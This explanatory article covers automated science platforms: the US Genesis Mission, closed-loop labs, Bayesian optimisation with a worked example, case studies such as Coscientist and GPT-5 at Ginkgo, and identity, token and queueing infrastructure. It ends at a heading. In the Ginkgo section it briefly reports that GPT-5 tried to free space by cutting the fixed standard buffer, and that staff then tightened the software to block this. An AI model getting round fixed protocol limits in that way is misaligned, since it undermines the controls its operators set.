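# AI-driven science platforms: how they connect laboratories, computers and data, and how they are governed

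## What an automated science platform is

An automated science platform is shared infrastructure through which AI systems can use instruments, computers, datasets and models belonging to several institutions. Scientists have long used robotic laboratories, supercomputers and data archives separately. A platform connects them so that software can look up earlier experiments, run a simulation, order a new measurement and read the result. The largest public attempt is the Genesis Mission, which the US government launched in November 2025 under the Department of Energy (DOE).

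A platform has five parts: instruments and robots, computers, data, models and agents. Instruments and robots produce new measurements. Computers run simulations and train models on data from past work. The models make predictions, such as how a molecule will behave. Some are foundation models, which developers train on broad data so that others can adapt them to many tasks. Agents are AI systems, today usually built around a language model, that pursue a goal over many steps by calling tools such as a simulation, a database or an instrument. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the executive order published in the Federal Register, lists six components because it counts simulation and design software separately from the supercomputers.

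Connecting this equipment into a platform takes mostly infrastructure and rules, as a project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee illustrates. *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes a greenhouse where a conveyor carries up to 520 trays of plants past five imaging stations, day and night. Every hour the new images go to the Frontier supercomputer, where software turns them into measurements such as leaf area. Biologists then ask about the measurements through a chat agent that runs in a separate cloud service. The project needed somewhere to run the agent, a way to get a trained model onto Frontier, one controlled entry point to language models, a common store for results, and a record of every step. None of these requirements is specific to plants, which is the argument for building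 the infrastructure once and sharing it.

Ownership is part of the definition too. Many of the public machines involved are user facilities, meaning publicly funded instruments or computers that outside researchers apply to use. The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, an X-ray source with about 40 beamlines, serves roughly 2,000 researchers a year, according to Bard, Snavely and colleagues (2022), in *LBNL Superfacility Project Report*. DOE's Office of Science has 28 user facilities, and its *Integrated Research Infrastructure Architecture Blueprint Activity* (2023) describes each as an independent enterprise with its own funding and management. So connecting two machines funded by the same agency can still require two organisations to agree. One option is to form a federation, in which institutions keep their own data and machines and accept common rules for access. ESnet, the network that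 links DOE's laboratories, uses the word this way for a proposed test system that the facilities would own and run together, "without a single centralized owner".

### One request, followed through the parts

Suppose a researcher wants a better electrolyte, the material (usually a liquid) that carries ions between a battery's two electrodes. Laboratories have already built systems for every step of this search, though not all in one place.

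The researcher types the request to an agent, which first has to turn "better" into something measurable. The Oak Ridge agent does this by asking questions until it has a complete plan, then waits for the researcher's confirmation before it uses the supercomputer. For an electrolyte, the plan needs a property to improve and a list of ingredients. Researchers at Japan's National Institute for Materials Science chose discharge time as the property and let the software pick five of sixteen additives, which gives 4,368 possible combinations (*NIMS-OS*, 2023).

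The agent next retrieves what other laboratories have already measured, to avoid repeating their measurements. The closest precedent for this stage and the next few is a European platform described in *Brokering between tenants for an international materials acceleration platform* (Vogler, Busk and colleagues, 2023). It connected a robot, a simulation program, a database and an optimiser (software that picks the next mixture to try) across five countries for two weeks of electrolyte work. The database keeps every result and can return measured and simulated values separately, which matters a good deal if a model will learn from them.

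A model can then estimate the conductivity of mixtures that nobody has made. The European system used a fairly small machine-learning model for this. *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) proposes a broader approach for solid electrolytes that combines language models with models of the forces between atoms, but so far it is only a framework, without results.

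Computers then run a slower, more detailed check on mixtures that look promising. Vogler and colleagues simulated two 250-nanosecond periods for the liquid to settle, followed by another 2,000 nanoseconds, and calculated how well the liquid conducts from the movement of its ions.

A robot then makes the actual mixture. The European optimiser describes a mixture by the proportion of each kind of molecule, because the simulations use numbers of molecules, but the robot's pumps are controlled by volume. The robot's software converts the proportions into volumes, and where no exact conversion exists, the robot makes the nearest mixture that its stock solutions allow. The liquid in the vial may therefore differ slightly from the one requested, and anyone reading the result later needs to know that.

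The measurement goes back into the database, and the optimiser uses it to choose the next experiment without a person choosing each step. This is called a closed loop. The Japanese robot tested 32 mixtures at a time. Its first plate was random because there were no results to learn from yet. The best mixture it tested turned up in the seventh cycle, after at most 224 tests, or about 5% of the 4,368 possible mixtures. One of the untested mixtures could be better.

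Even a fast loop has to wait for battery tests. *ALBATROSS* (2025), which describes a robotic system for building and testing coin cells, identifies long-term testing of the finished cell as the main bottleneck in judging an electrolyte. Mixing and assembly are quick by comparison. A later European study, *Autonomous Battery Optimization by Deploying Distributed Experiments and Simulations* (Vogler, Steensen and colleagues, 2024), partly addressed this problem by adding cell assembly, cell testing and early prediction of lifetime to the network. Each partner kept control of its own equipment, so this was a federation in the sense above.

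A platform can host a closed loop without being one itself. The White House promises a "unified, closed-loop AI platform" in *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025). The Oak Ridge case is looser, because people carried out part of the work. When leaf area suddenly fell in five plants, the agent suggested that watering had failed, and technicians watered them.

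### What it is easily confused with

A supercomputing centre supplies one of the five parts. Its users bring their own data, submit a job and wait in a queue. Linking the centre to an instrument has sometimes required a person. Bard and colleagues report that before Berkeley Lab automated the work, a member of its computing staff had to be present to supervise data movement and analysis for experiments at an X-ray laser elsewhere in California.

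A data repository is also only one part of an automated science platform. The AlphaFold database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and biologists use it constantly, but they cannot order an experiment through it to test a prediction they doubt.

Cloud laboratories are closer to being platforms. Customers send experiments as code, and robots and technicians at a remote site carry them out. Emerald Cloud Lab is the best-known commercial example. *LAP* (2026), which proposes a common protocol between agents and instruments, describes it as a closed, proprietary system in which outside agents cannot find or use individual instruments. It therefore has one owner and one catalogue. Several such laboratories would form a platform if they accepted the same code and shared their data standards. The US National Science Foundation has a $100 million programme to build roughly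 this (Yang, Chen and colleagues, *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, 2026).

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, insists that software must make the choice, since robots that follow a fixed list are ordinary automation. A self-driving laboratory usually sits in one place and does one kind of experiment, and a platform might contain dozens of them. The two can overlap. *LAP* describes a single search for laser materials that ran across laboratories in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka, tested more than 1,000 candidates and picked out 21. This is usually called a networked self-driving laboratory, but with five sites and one shared process it meets most of the definition of a platform, if only for one search.

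An "AI scientist" is a program that would use a science platform, as a human researcher would. King reserves the term for a system that forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, interprets the results and revises its hypotheses. Most existing AI scientists have little need for a platform. Yang and colleagues observe that developers build and test them mainly within computer science, where the experiment is itself a piece of code. In chemistry or biology, a person still has to turn the program's suggestion into a procedure that a real instrument can follow, and check that it is safe.

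### Two hard cases

A chatbot that only searches public papers has a model and data of a sort, but it is not a platform because it cannot run a simulation or order a measurement to test a hypothesis. King would class it as an AI scientific assistant. It might still be useful, since reading alone can produce a good hypothesis. In 1986, Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, purely by connecting two bodies of literature that nobody had connected before.

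A system's user interface doesn't show whether it is an automated science platform. The Oak Ridge chat window answers some questions from an index of earlier findings, using two calls to a language model, and in that mode it is hardly more than a chatbot that searches papers. Other questions in the same window start an image analysis on the Frontier supercomputer.

The other case is harder. According to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a survey of AI in scientific discovery, the drug company Recursion has a laboratory with robots, large biological datasets, foundation models and its own computing system, and runs millions of experiments a week. A company that had all of this but let nobody else use it would have the five parts, and would probably have joined them better than any public programme has. Its system would still not be a platform under the definition, because everything would belong to one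 institution.

Drawing the line at ownership is somewhat arbitrary from an engineer's point of view, since the closed loop inside the company may be identical to one that spans ten universities. The line matters because a second owner brings problems that a single owner can settle by giving an instruction: whose rules bind the agent, who may see the data, and who pays when a robot damages something. At Oak Ridge, the agents could not directly cross the security boundaries of the cloud service and the Frontier supercomputer, even though the greenhouse and Frontier belong to the same national laboratory. Rosendo and colleagues leave deployments across several laboratories to future work, so Oak Ridge is a modest and perhaps borderline example of a platform.

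Closed company laboratories fall outside the definition but are still important. Lila Sciences has raised about half a billion dollars for robotic laboratories, and Periodic Labs has raised $300 million. In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) contrast these sums with much smaller academic budgets. A closed laboratory could also join a platform later with little rebuilding. The system that Vogler and colleagues designed, for example, can accept an entire automated laboratory as a single participant. They call participants "tenants" because they thought "agent" suggested hidden or even malicious purposes.

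### Where the idea came from

The effort to link instruments to supercomputers began because new detectors produced more data than the computers beside them could handle. Researchers at Berkeley Lab proposed a "superfacility" in the early 2010s, and a three-year project that started in 2019 tested the idea with eight science teams. Bard and colleagues report that five of the teams ended up with pipelines that analysed data from distant instruments without routine human intervention. One team, which maps galaxies with a telescope in Arizona, wanted each night's distance measurements ready by the next morning. In 2022 DOE asked more than 150 experts to plan similar links for all 28 of its user facilities, and the resulting programme started around the beginning of 2024, according to a talk Bard (2025) gave to particle physicists. The software in these projects moved and analysed data, but people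 still decided what to measure.

In self-driving laboratories, machines took over part of that decision. King traces the first AI control of laboratory equipment to Jan Żytkow and colleagues in 1990. He credits Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s, as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment. King led the Adam project, so he is not a neutral judge. Adam's successor, Eve, screened drug candidates and set the pattern for later self-driving laboratories.

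Automated experiments on batteries soon followed. *Autonomous discovery of battery electrolytes with robotic experimentation and machine-learning* (2020) reports a new sodium electrolyte found after 40 hours without human intervention, though people had chosen the four salts the robot could use. *Autonomous optimization of nonaqueous battery electrolytes via robotic experimentation and machine learning* (2021) reports a gain of about threefold over manual work, which is useful but far less than the more excited claims about the field.

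Language models then learned to call tools. In 2023, Coscientist combined them with web search, code execution and laboratory automation to design and perform chemistry tasks. ChemCrow gave a language model 18 chemistry tools, each of which needed its own custom connection, according to *LAP*. *SCP* (2025), a proposal for a common protocol, found that most such systems were tied to one laboratory and hard to reuse. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues had already described autonomous laboratories as "isolated islands". By November 2025, all five parts existed, but most of the connections between them were custom-built.

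### Four questions to keep apart

Suppose the electrolyte search ranks one mixture first. To explain how the platform works, we would describe how the software picked that mixture and how the request got from one institution's machines to another's. We would also need to know who decided that batteries deserved the robot time and who may use the measurements afterwards, but these questions can't be settled by good engineering because they are about control.

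Whether the mixture really is better is another separate question. A faulty cell or a mislabelled dataset can put the wrong liquid first, and only a check independent of the original system can reveal the mistake. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues think verifying candidates is now harder than producing them, which has become easy. Finally, somebody has to supervise robots that handle flammable solvents overnight, and decide which steps need a person's approval. A platform could do well on any one of these and badly on the rest. It might run smoothly for years under a single owner whom nobody can question, or share its machines generously but lead to many published results that nobody has checked.

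## How an AI system chooses and runs experiments

A closed loop has six steps: set a goal, model what is already known, choose an experiment, run it, measure the result and update the model. The last four steps then repeat. PoLARIS, a self-driving laboratory that researchers from North Carolina State University and Brown University described in May 2026, completed 120 experiments this way in 12 hours. The aim was to make lead-free nanocrystals brighter, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*.

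As in the electrolyte search, the goal has to be measurable, and the PoLARIS researchers chose brightness. They also chose the starting materials and let the software vary their proportions, the temperature and the reaction time. These choices define the search space, which is every recipe the loop could try.

The model of what is known is usually far smaller than a language model. A common choice is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar recipes give similar results. For each untested recipe, it predicts a result and estimates the uncertainty, which is larger for recipes less like those the robot has already tried. A formula then combines the prediction and uncertainty into a score, and the robot tests the recipe with the highest score.

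In PoLARIS, each reaction takes place in a small flowing droplet that acts as a miniature reactor. Instruments measure the product's optical properties, and the software uses the results to update its predictions. Even a dim crystal is useful, because it lowers the predictions for similar recipes. A loop of this kind stops when time or materials run out, or when no remaining recipe seems likely to bring enough improvement to justify another test.

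### Picking the next experiment

This way of searching is called Bayesian optimisation. The score that it most often uses is expected improvement, the average amount by which an experiment would beat the best result so far:

`EI = (μ − f*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − f*)/σ`

μ is the predicted result, σ is its uncertainty (a standard deviation) and `f*` is the best result so far. The model represents the unknown result as a bell curve centred on μ. Φ(z) is the share of that curve above `f*`, which is the chance of an improvement. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. The first term gives weight to a high prediction, and the second gives weight to uncertainty.

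The formula gives the expected gain from an experiment. If the result beats the current best, the gain is the difference between the two. Otherwise the gain is zero, because the laboratory still has its earlier recipe. Averaging the gain over the whole bell curve gives the two terms above.

Suppose the best yield so far is 60%, and the model offers two candidates:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
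|---|---|---|
| Predicted yield (μ) | 62 | 58 |
| Uncertainty (σ) | 2 | 10 |
| z | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Chance of beating 60 | 84% | 42% |
| Average gain if it does | 2.6 | 7.3 |
| Expected improvement | 2.2 | 3.1 |

The loop picks B, although B will probably yield less than the laboratory's existing recipe, which yields 60. A will probably beat 60, but only slightly, since a yield of 66 would be two standard deviations above its prediction. B could plausibly reach 70. It could also yield only 45, but the formula counts both 45 and 59 as no gain.

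Suppose the robot tests B and gets 66. That becomes the best result so far, and A's expected improvement falls from 2.2 to about 0.02, so there is almost no reason to test A. If B had yielded 50 instead, A's expected improvement would have stayed at 2.2 (assuming the two recipes are too different for B's result to change the model's prediction for A much), and the system would probably have tested A next.

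The choice depends heavily on an accurate estimate of uncertainty. If B's uncertainty were below about 7.7 rather than 10, the loop would pick A. A model that underestimates uncertainty will therefore keep testing small variations on its best recipe, while one that overestimates it will explore too widely. The formula also assumes that a bad result does no more harm than a good one, which is false if a failed reaction blocks the tubing or uses up a rare sample. Finally, it scores one experiment at a time. A robot that fills a whole plate needs a modified version, because the highest-scoring recipes are often nearly identical.

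### What a language model adds

A Bayesian optimiser can only suggest recipes made from the ingredients it is given, and it doesn't explain why a recipe worked. A language-model agent can read papers, propose a hypothesis, write the code that runs an instrument, and call an optimiser as one of its tools. In catalysis research, *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models* recommends language models mainly for this kind of retrieval, planning and tool use. According to the review, most studies so far are proofs of concept, with constrained tasks and considerable human oversight.

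Coscientist, a chemistry agent, was an early example. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 four commands: search the web, run Python code, look up instrument documentation, and run an experiment. They asked it to carry out two well-known reactions, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, with a robot that moves liquids between wells on a plate. Coscientist looked up the reactions, picked suitable ingredients from those on the plate, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's code. Its first version of the code used a wrong command for the heating module, which was newer than GPT-4's training data. Coscientist then consulted the manual and corrected the command.

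The researchers chose both reactions, supplied the ingredients and moved the plates by hand, though they report that no person made any of the decisions during the run. Chemical analysis showed that both intended products had formed. This was impressive for software in 2023, but chemists had been running both reactions for decades, so the experiment tested whether the agent could follow known chemistry on a real machine.

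Coscientist needed more help in other tests. When it had to work out which wells held red, yellow and blue liquid from their light absorption, it succeeded only when prompted to think about how colours absorb light. It also wrote valid code for an instrument at Emerald Cloud Lab, but the instrument injected an air bubble along with the caffeine sample. Boiko and colleagues took this as a sign that cloud laboratories need automatic quality control.

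Boiko and colleagues also compared GPT-4 directly with Bayesian optimisation, and GPT-4 did better. They ran the comparison without a robot, using two published datasets that already contained the yield for every combination of conditions. Each "experiment" was a lookup in a table, and each run allowed at most 20. GPT-4 found good conditions sooner and its choices improved as it went, whereas the optimiser's average pick stayed close to random. The researchers caution that the optimiser may have used more of its tries to explore. They also couldn't tell whether GPT-4 had seen the datasets in training, although they think its first guesses would have been better if it had. I don't think this is evidence that a language model should replace the optimiser, particularly when an agent can use one.

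### What it costs in repeatability

A Bayesian optimiser will choose the same experiment every time if it is given the same data, settings and random seed. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can lead to a different plan. Coscientist's choice of ingredients changed from run to run, though Boiko and colleagues found that it never chose a chemically wrong partner for either of the two reactions. Suppliers also update and withdraw their models, which can make an old search impossible to rerun.

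Another laboratory can still repeat the winning recipe if someone has recorded it properly, but it may be unable to repeat the search that found it. That makes it harder to tell whether the agent is good at searching or got lucky once. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems, most of which work only on computers. It found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or step-by-step logs needed to reproduce a run.

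One remedy is to run the agent many times and report how often it succeeds. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory did this with AutoLabs, an agent that turns a chemist's request into instructions for a laboratory robot. They tested 20 versions of the agent on five experiments, running each version ten times, according to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*. The final version's instructions loaded correctly every time for four of the experiments and had occasional problems on the fifth. Loading is an easier test than running, and the robot fully carried out only two of the five. AutoLabs also checks its instructions before the robot receives them. Unguided checks caught more errors in chemical amounts, but sometimes added unnecessary steps with water.

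A group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden instead gave the language model a smaller job. In its yeast laboratory, a separate program searches about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for explicit logical rules. Combined with measurements of the yeast's chemistry, these rules produced 1,933 hypotheses. The group used the language model only after that, to design experiments and translate them into machine instructions, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*. Anyone can inspect the rules behind a hypothesis, which is harder to do with a language model's reasoning. People still set the boundaries of the research and did some of the physical work. One finding was that a compound called aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid.

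### GPT-5 and the protein laboratory

The largest well-documented test of a language model directing a robotic laboratory comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a cloud laboratory in Boston. Their staff set the goal of lowering the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, salts, fuel and the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of in living cells. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure how much each mixture has made.

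In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments over six months. In each round, GPT-5 designed plates with 78 different mixtures, with each mixture repeated in four wells. Software rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots then mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured the glow, and GPT-5 received the results and designed the next round. The six rounds used 480 plates, and the whole project tested about 36,000 mixtures.

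The best mixture made protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Smith and colleagues used the same ingredient prices as the earlier group but did not rerun that group's recipe beside their own, so the $698 comes from the earlier paper.

People did more of the work than the term "GPT-5-driven" might suggest. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instrument protocols, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. When GPT-5 wrote in its notes that identical wells were giving very different results, the staff reformulated several stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had requested, including several cheap ones that turned out to be central to the published recipe. GPT-5 had suggested these before anyone showed it that recipe.

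It is hard to say how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, just after the staff changed the DNA, improved the bacterial extract, gave GPT-5 web access and data-analysis tools, and showed it the paper with the $698 recipe. Because Smith and colleagues made these changes together, nobody can separate their effects. They also did not run an ordinary Bayesian optimiser on the same robots for comparison.

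The laboratory's staff were also partly responsible for the lower cost, because they decided to use less of the expensive ingredients. Bacterial extract and DNA make up more than 90% of the cost of the published recipe. The new mixtures contain less of both, but the laboratory's standard procedure fixed those amounts, and GPT-5 varied the other ingredients. Based on the paper's figures, a litre of the new mixture costs roughly $390 less than a litre of the old one, and cheaper reagents seem to account for only about $65 of that. GPT-5 still made a real contribution, mostly by finding mixtures that made plenty of protein with less extract and DNA.

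GPT-5 made few outright errors. Smith and colleagues found basic design flaws in two of the 480 plates. In one of them, a mistake in converting units left every well with nothing but two sugars. The same staff retested the best mixtures by hand, and no outside laboratory helped judge the result. The two companies paid for the study, and everyone who wrote the paper had worked for one of them.

### When the model also proposes the problem

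People decided what to optimise in the Ginkgo project, but a later project left more of that decision to the model. *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (OpenAI, 2026) reports the outcome of connecting GPT-5.4 to Maria, the AI system and robotic laboratory of the chemistry company Molecule.one, which worked with OpenAI on the project. GPT-5.4 proposed working on a difficult version of the Chan-Lam coupling, a reaction that joins two building blocks common in drugs. It also hypothesised that TEMPO, a mild oxidant, would raise the yield.

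Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%, according to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*. These yields are low, but drug chemists often need only enough of a compound to test it. Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand for 14 pairs of starting materials and saw higher yields for 11, which is better evidence than the robot's measurements alone.

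Scientists wrote the prompts, corrected some procedures, gave final approval for the experiments, did the manual checks and wrote the paper. Molecule.one's chief executive said that four outside chemists had reviewed the work and found it new enough to publish. In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, sjastrzebski writes that the project took three months from the first idea to a finished preprint.

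A month after this announcement, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues concluded that no AI system had yet made a new discovery and confirmed it by experiment entirely on its own. Systems that did most of their own reasoning still needed people to run the experiments, and other researchers had disputed whether the products of the most automated synthesis laboratory were new.

Molecule.one tried again in October 2026, this time with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers asked for a valuable new reaction that could run in a single container. Within three days, the system produced a detailed plan to join two common building blocks by removing a nitrogen atom from between them. Chemists adjusted the plan, and robots ran 384 experiments, almost all of which failed. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that chemists traced the problem to two incompatible ingredients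 present in nearly every experiment. Neither the chemists nor the AI had identified the incompatibility beforehand.

One of the planned experiments happened to avoid the bad combination, and it worked. The chemists and the AI built the next round around it, and 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, then six of seven in a final test. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* advertises that Gemini and Maria "conceived and validated" the process in 31 days. The chemists contributed more than that phrase implies, since without their diagnosis the second round might have repeated the first round's failure. Still, a month is very fast for a new reaction, and the original idea came from the AI.

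### What the apparatus allows

A loop can only choose experiments that its machines can perform. If the best recipe needs high pressure and the robot has no pressure vessel, the optimiser will never score that recipe, because pressure isn't one of its variables. More data can't fix this, and the results won't show that a better recipe exists outside the search space.

Even a laboratory with modern equipment can narrowly limit an AI system's experiments, as Ginkgo's did with GPT-5. Each reaction had to fit into 20 microlitres, and the fixed ingredients took up almost half of that. GPT-5 once tried to make room by cutting the standard buffer, and the staff tightened the software to prevent a repeat. GPT-5 also proposed several enzymes to lower the cost, but the staff couldn't buy most of them, so the idea went largely untested. Smith and colleagues kept GPT-5 from writing its own robot protocols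 so that it would explore biology instead of debugging machines. This was probably sensible, but any new kind of experiment had to wait for a person to program it.

The equipment also affects which recipe looks best. The robots used plates with 384 tiny wells, where mixtures get less oxygen than in a test tube. The mixture that was cheapest in tubes made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the wells, the lowest well result of the six best mixtures. Another mixture made 2.77 in tubes and 0.78 in the wells, although its well results varied a lot. A loop that used only the well results would have ranked the second mixture above the first. The staff found the first because they picked a varied group of good mixtures and retested them in larger containers.

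Sharing a laboratory can also change an experiment. When Ginkgo's machines were busy, plates meant to incubate for 20 hours sometimes stayed in for up to 30. From the fourth round, the staff gave GPT-5 the actual times so that it could account for the difference. Without that information, a model could easily attribute the effect of longer incubation to a better recipe.

Flexible robots would help, but automating one step often moves the delay to the next. Molecule.one's chief executive told TechCrunch that existing laboratories are organised around people, and that small, usually unnoticed details can make automation fail, according to IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*. His company therefore designed its laboratory and its AI together. This may well work better, but it also makes the AI harder to use with another laboratory's machines.

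### Moving a method to another field

People have used Bayesian optimisation on problems ranging from batteries to proteins, but its settings are much less general than its mathematics. A Gaussian process needs an assumption about how quickly results change as a recipe changes. In a mixture of salts, the yield may rise and fall smoothly, so one test helps predict the results of similar mixtures. In a search for catalysts, replacing a single metal can change the results drastically, and a model tuned on the salts would greatly underestimate the uncertainty in its predictions for untested metals.

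The number of experiments a laboratory can run also differs. The Ginkgo project tested around 200 mixtures a day. A laboratory that could make five samples a day in a furnace would need almost 20 years to test as many as the whole project did, so it would have to choose each one much more carefully. The green protein was also convenient because its glow is quick to measure. Battery lifetime and drug safety take longer to measure, and a loop that optimises a quick substitute may find something that scores well on that measure but fails at the real task.

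A language model brings some knowledge to a new field, but it is uneven. GPT-4 had not been trained on the programming language that Emerald Cloud Lab uses, so Coscientist could write it only after the researchers supplied the documentation. In the Gemini project, the system misread some of the papers it cited. An agent that does well on a reaction with thousands of published examples may do much worse on a material that only a few groups have studied.

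There is little direct evidence on how well these methods transfer between fields, and applying them to even a slightly different problem in the same field can be difficult. Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on 12 other proteins. A standard laboratory test clearly showed six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) therefore limits its claim to one protein and one production system.

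## How laboratories, computers and models are connected

A robot and an optimiser in the same room may need only a cable and a shared password. If the robot belongs to a university and the optimiser runs on a national laboratory's supercomputer, someone has to settle who is sending each request, how it gets through the firewall, how to transfer the images, how long the job waits in a queue and which version of a model analyses the images. The robot also has to accept commands from software its manufacturer didn't plan for.

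Separate software tools deal with these problems, and many of them are older than the Genesis Mission. The American Science Cloud, the set of shared services through which DOE delivers the Genesis platform, is largely an attempt to put these tools behind common interfaces. The goal in slides from an early American Science Cloud webinar was a single programming interface for DOE's instruments, computers, data and software. A project that crosses institutions still has to combine several of these tools.

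### Identity and permission

Every institution keeps its own list of users, so a researcher who works with four laboratories could need four accounts. Single sign-on lets her use one account for all of them. She selects her employer on the platform's login page, which redirects her to the employer's login page. The employer checks her password and sends back a signed confirmation of who she is, which the platform accepts without receiving the password. Computer scientists call this federated identity, because each institution still verifies its own users.

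American Science Cloud's *Getting Started* lists direct logins for Argonne, Berkeley, Oak Ridge and SLAC, an accelerator laboratory in California. Staff at Livermore, Los Alamos, Pacific Northwest and Sandia use a department-wide login that may work only from inside their laboratory's network. Anyone else, including most university researchers, has to apply for a separate account, even though single sign-on should make that unnecessary. A login alone doesn't give access to computing time or models. DOE awards these to projects, so a researcher also has to join a project and wait for its leader to approve her.

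DOE demonstrated the login in a pre-recorded video in July 2026. Gina Tourassi, who leads computing at Oak Ridge, described it as an administrative challenge as well as a technical one, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Access is still limited to first-phase Genesis research teams that have approval to use the platform's language models, according to American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

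An agent that works overnight can't stop to ask for a password, so it usually uses a token, a string of characters that its user creates after logging in. Software attaches the token to each request as proof of permission. The Department of Energy's *OpenCode Setup Reference Card v3* (2026) describes a coding agent that uses its user's personal access token to reach the platform's language models. But anyone who obtains the token can do whatever it allows until it expires.

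Narrower tokens reduce the risk. In *SciTokens* (2019), Withers, Brown and colleagues proposed tokens that each permit only particular actions on particular data. They wanted to improve reliability as well as security, because workflows kept failing when a credential expired or didn't match the task. Oak Ridge ties each token to a project. *Enabling Seamless Transitions from Experimental to Production HPC for Interactive Workflows* (2025) describes how the user creates a token on a website and a program sends it with each request. Oak Ridge's system then checks the user's and the project's permissions before it runs anything.

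Ferreira da Silva and colleagues call identity and delegated permission the most often cited obstacle to agents that work across facilities. They favour signed permissions that expire after one call, which some commercial systems already issue. These would limit the damage from a stolen token or an agent's mistake, but they would also bring back the failures that Withers and colleagues described unless software renews the permissions reliably.

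### Messages, files and queues

A supercomputing centre's firewall normally blocks connections from outside. To let an instrument exchange messages with a running job, a researcher at Oak Ridge used to have to get a machine to host a message service, install the service, request firewall exceptions, and keep everything secure and running. *Secure API-Driven Research Automation to Accelerate Scientific Discovery* (Skluzacek, Prentice and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement called the Secure Scientific Service Mesh, or S3M. A researcher can now start a message service close to the supercomputer with one request and shut it down with another. Programs on both sides of the firewall open outgoing connections to the service to leave or collect messages, so neither side has to accept connections from the other. In June 2025, S3M was available only to Oak Ridge's internal users, on some of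 its clusters.

A message service suits short instructions, but not the hundreds of gigabytes of data that the Oak Ridge greenhouse produces each day. Globus, a file-transfer service that laboratories have used for at least a decade, handles these larger transfers. A person or an agent names a source and a destination, and Globus copies the files in the background and reports whether the transfer worked. Rosendo and colleagues argue that the Genesis platform should leave this job to Globus, since a new service would duplicate mature software and have to keep up with every facility's transfer rules. A project can also avoid much of the copying, as the greenhouse project does by keeping its full-size data on Frontier's file system and publishing only small products, such as thumbnails and measurements.

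Queues are harder to fix because they come from sharing an expensive machine. A supercomputer's scheduler holds each job until enough processors are free. *Federated Learning on the American Science Cloud using APPFL* (Li, Chunduru and colleagues, 2026) points out that these schedulers suit a few long jobs. A closed loop often needs many short jobs, and each may have to wait in the queue.

To reduce queuing delays, projects can do predictable work in advance or pack many small tasks into one job so that they queue only once. An agent can also check which supercomputer is less busy, and a common interface makes it easier to switch. Childers (2026) reported in *Intro to AmSC for HEP*, a talk for particle physicists, that by May 2026 the American Science Cloud had such an interface for submitting jobs to the centres at Argonne, Berkeley and Oak Ridge. Li and colleagues want facilities to start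 a job automatically whenever a particular event occurs. Guaranteeing a quick start would probably require keeping some processors idle, which would make other users wait longer.

### Model versions and instruments

Two laboratories can run the same analysis and get different results because one has an older copy of the model. A model catalogue helps prevent this by giving each version a label that any machine can use to request it. At Oak Ridge, the software on Frontier first looks for a copy on the local disk and downloads one from the catalogue only if it finds none. The record of each run includes the model version, so a biologist can check later which one produced the leaf measurements.

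Language models usually run on their supplier's computers or a shared server, and projects reach them through a model gateway, a single controlled entry point to models from several suppliers. The gateway handles passwords and spending limits. It also lets operators replace a model without changing the agent's code. Rosendo and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it may be a disadvantage for a scientist in the middle of an experiment, because the agent could start giving different answers. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend treating models like instruments, with recorded versions and planned retirement.

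American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)*, the page that documents the Genesis gateway, lists agent workflows, data discovery and model evaluation as planned but not yet active. The platform's list of frequently asked questions, however, describes them as things the gateway does.

Instruments are further behind. Most still come without a standard control interface, according to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, so someone has to write a driver, a program that translates general commands into ones the machine accepts. The SiLA 2 standard reduces this work because instruments that follow it present their commands in a common form, regardless of manufacturer. A laboratory can then add a layer through which agents use these instruments.

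### How agents reach tools and each other

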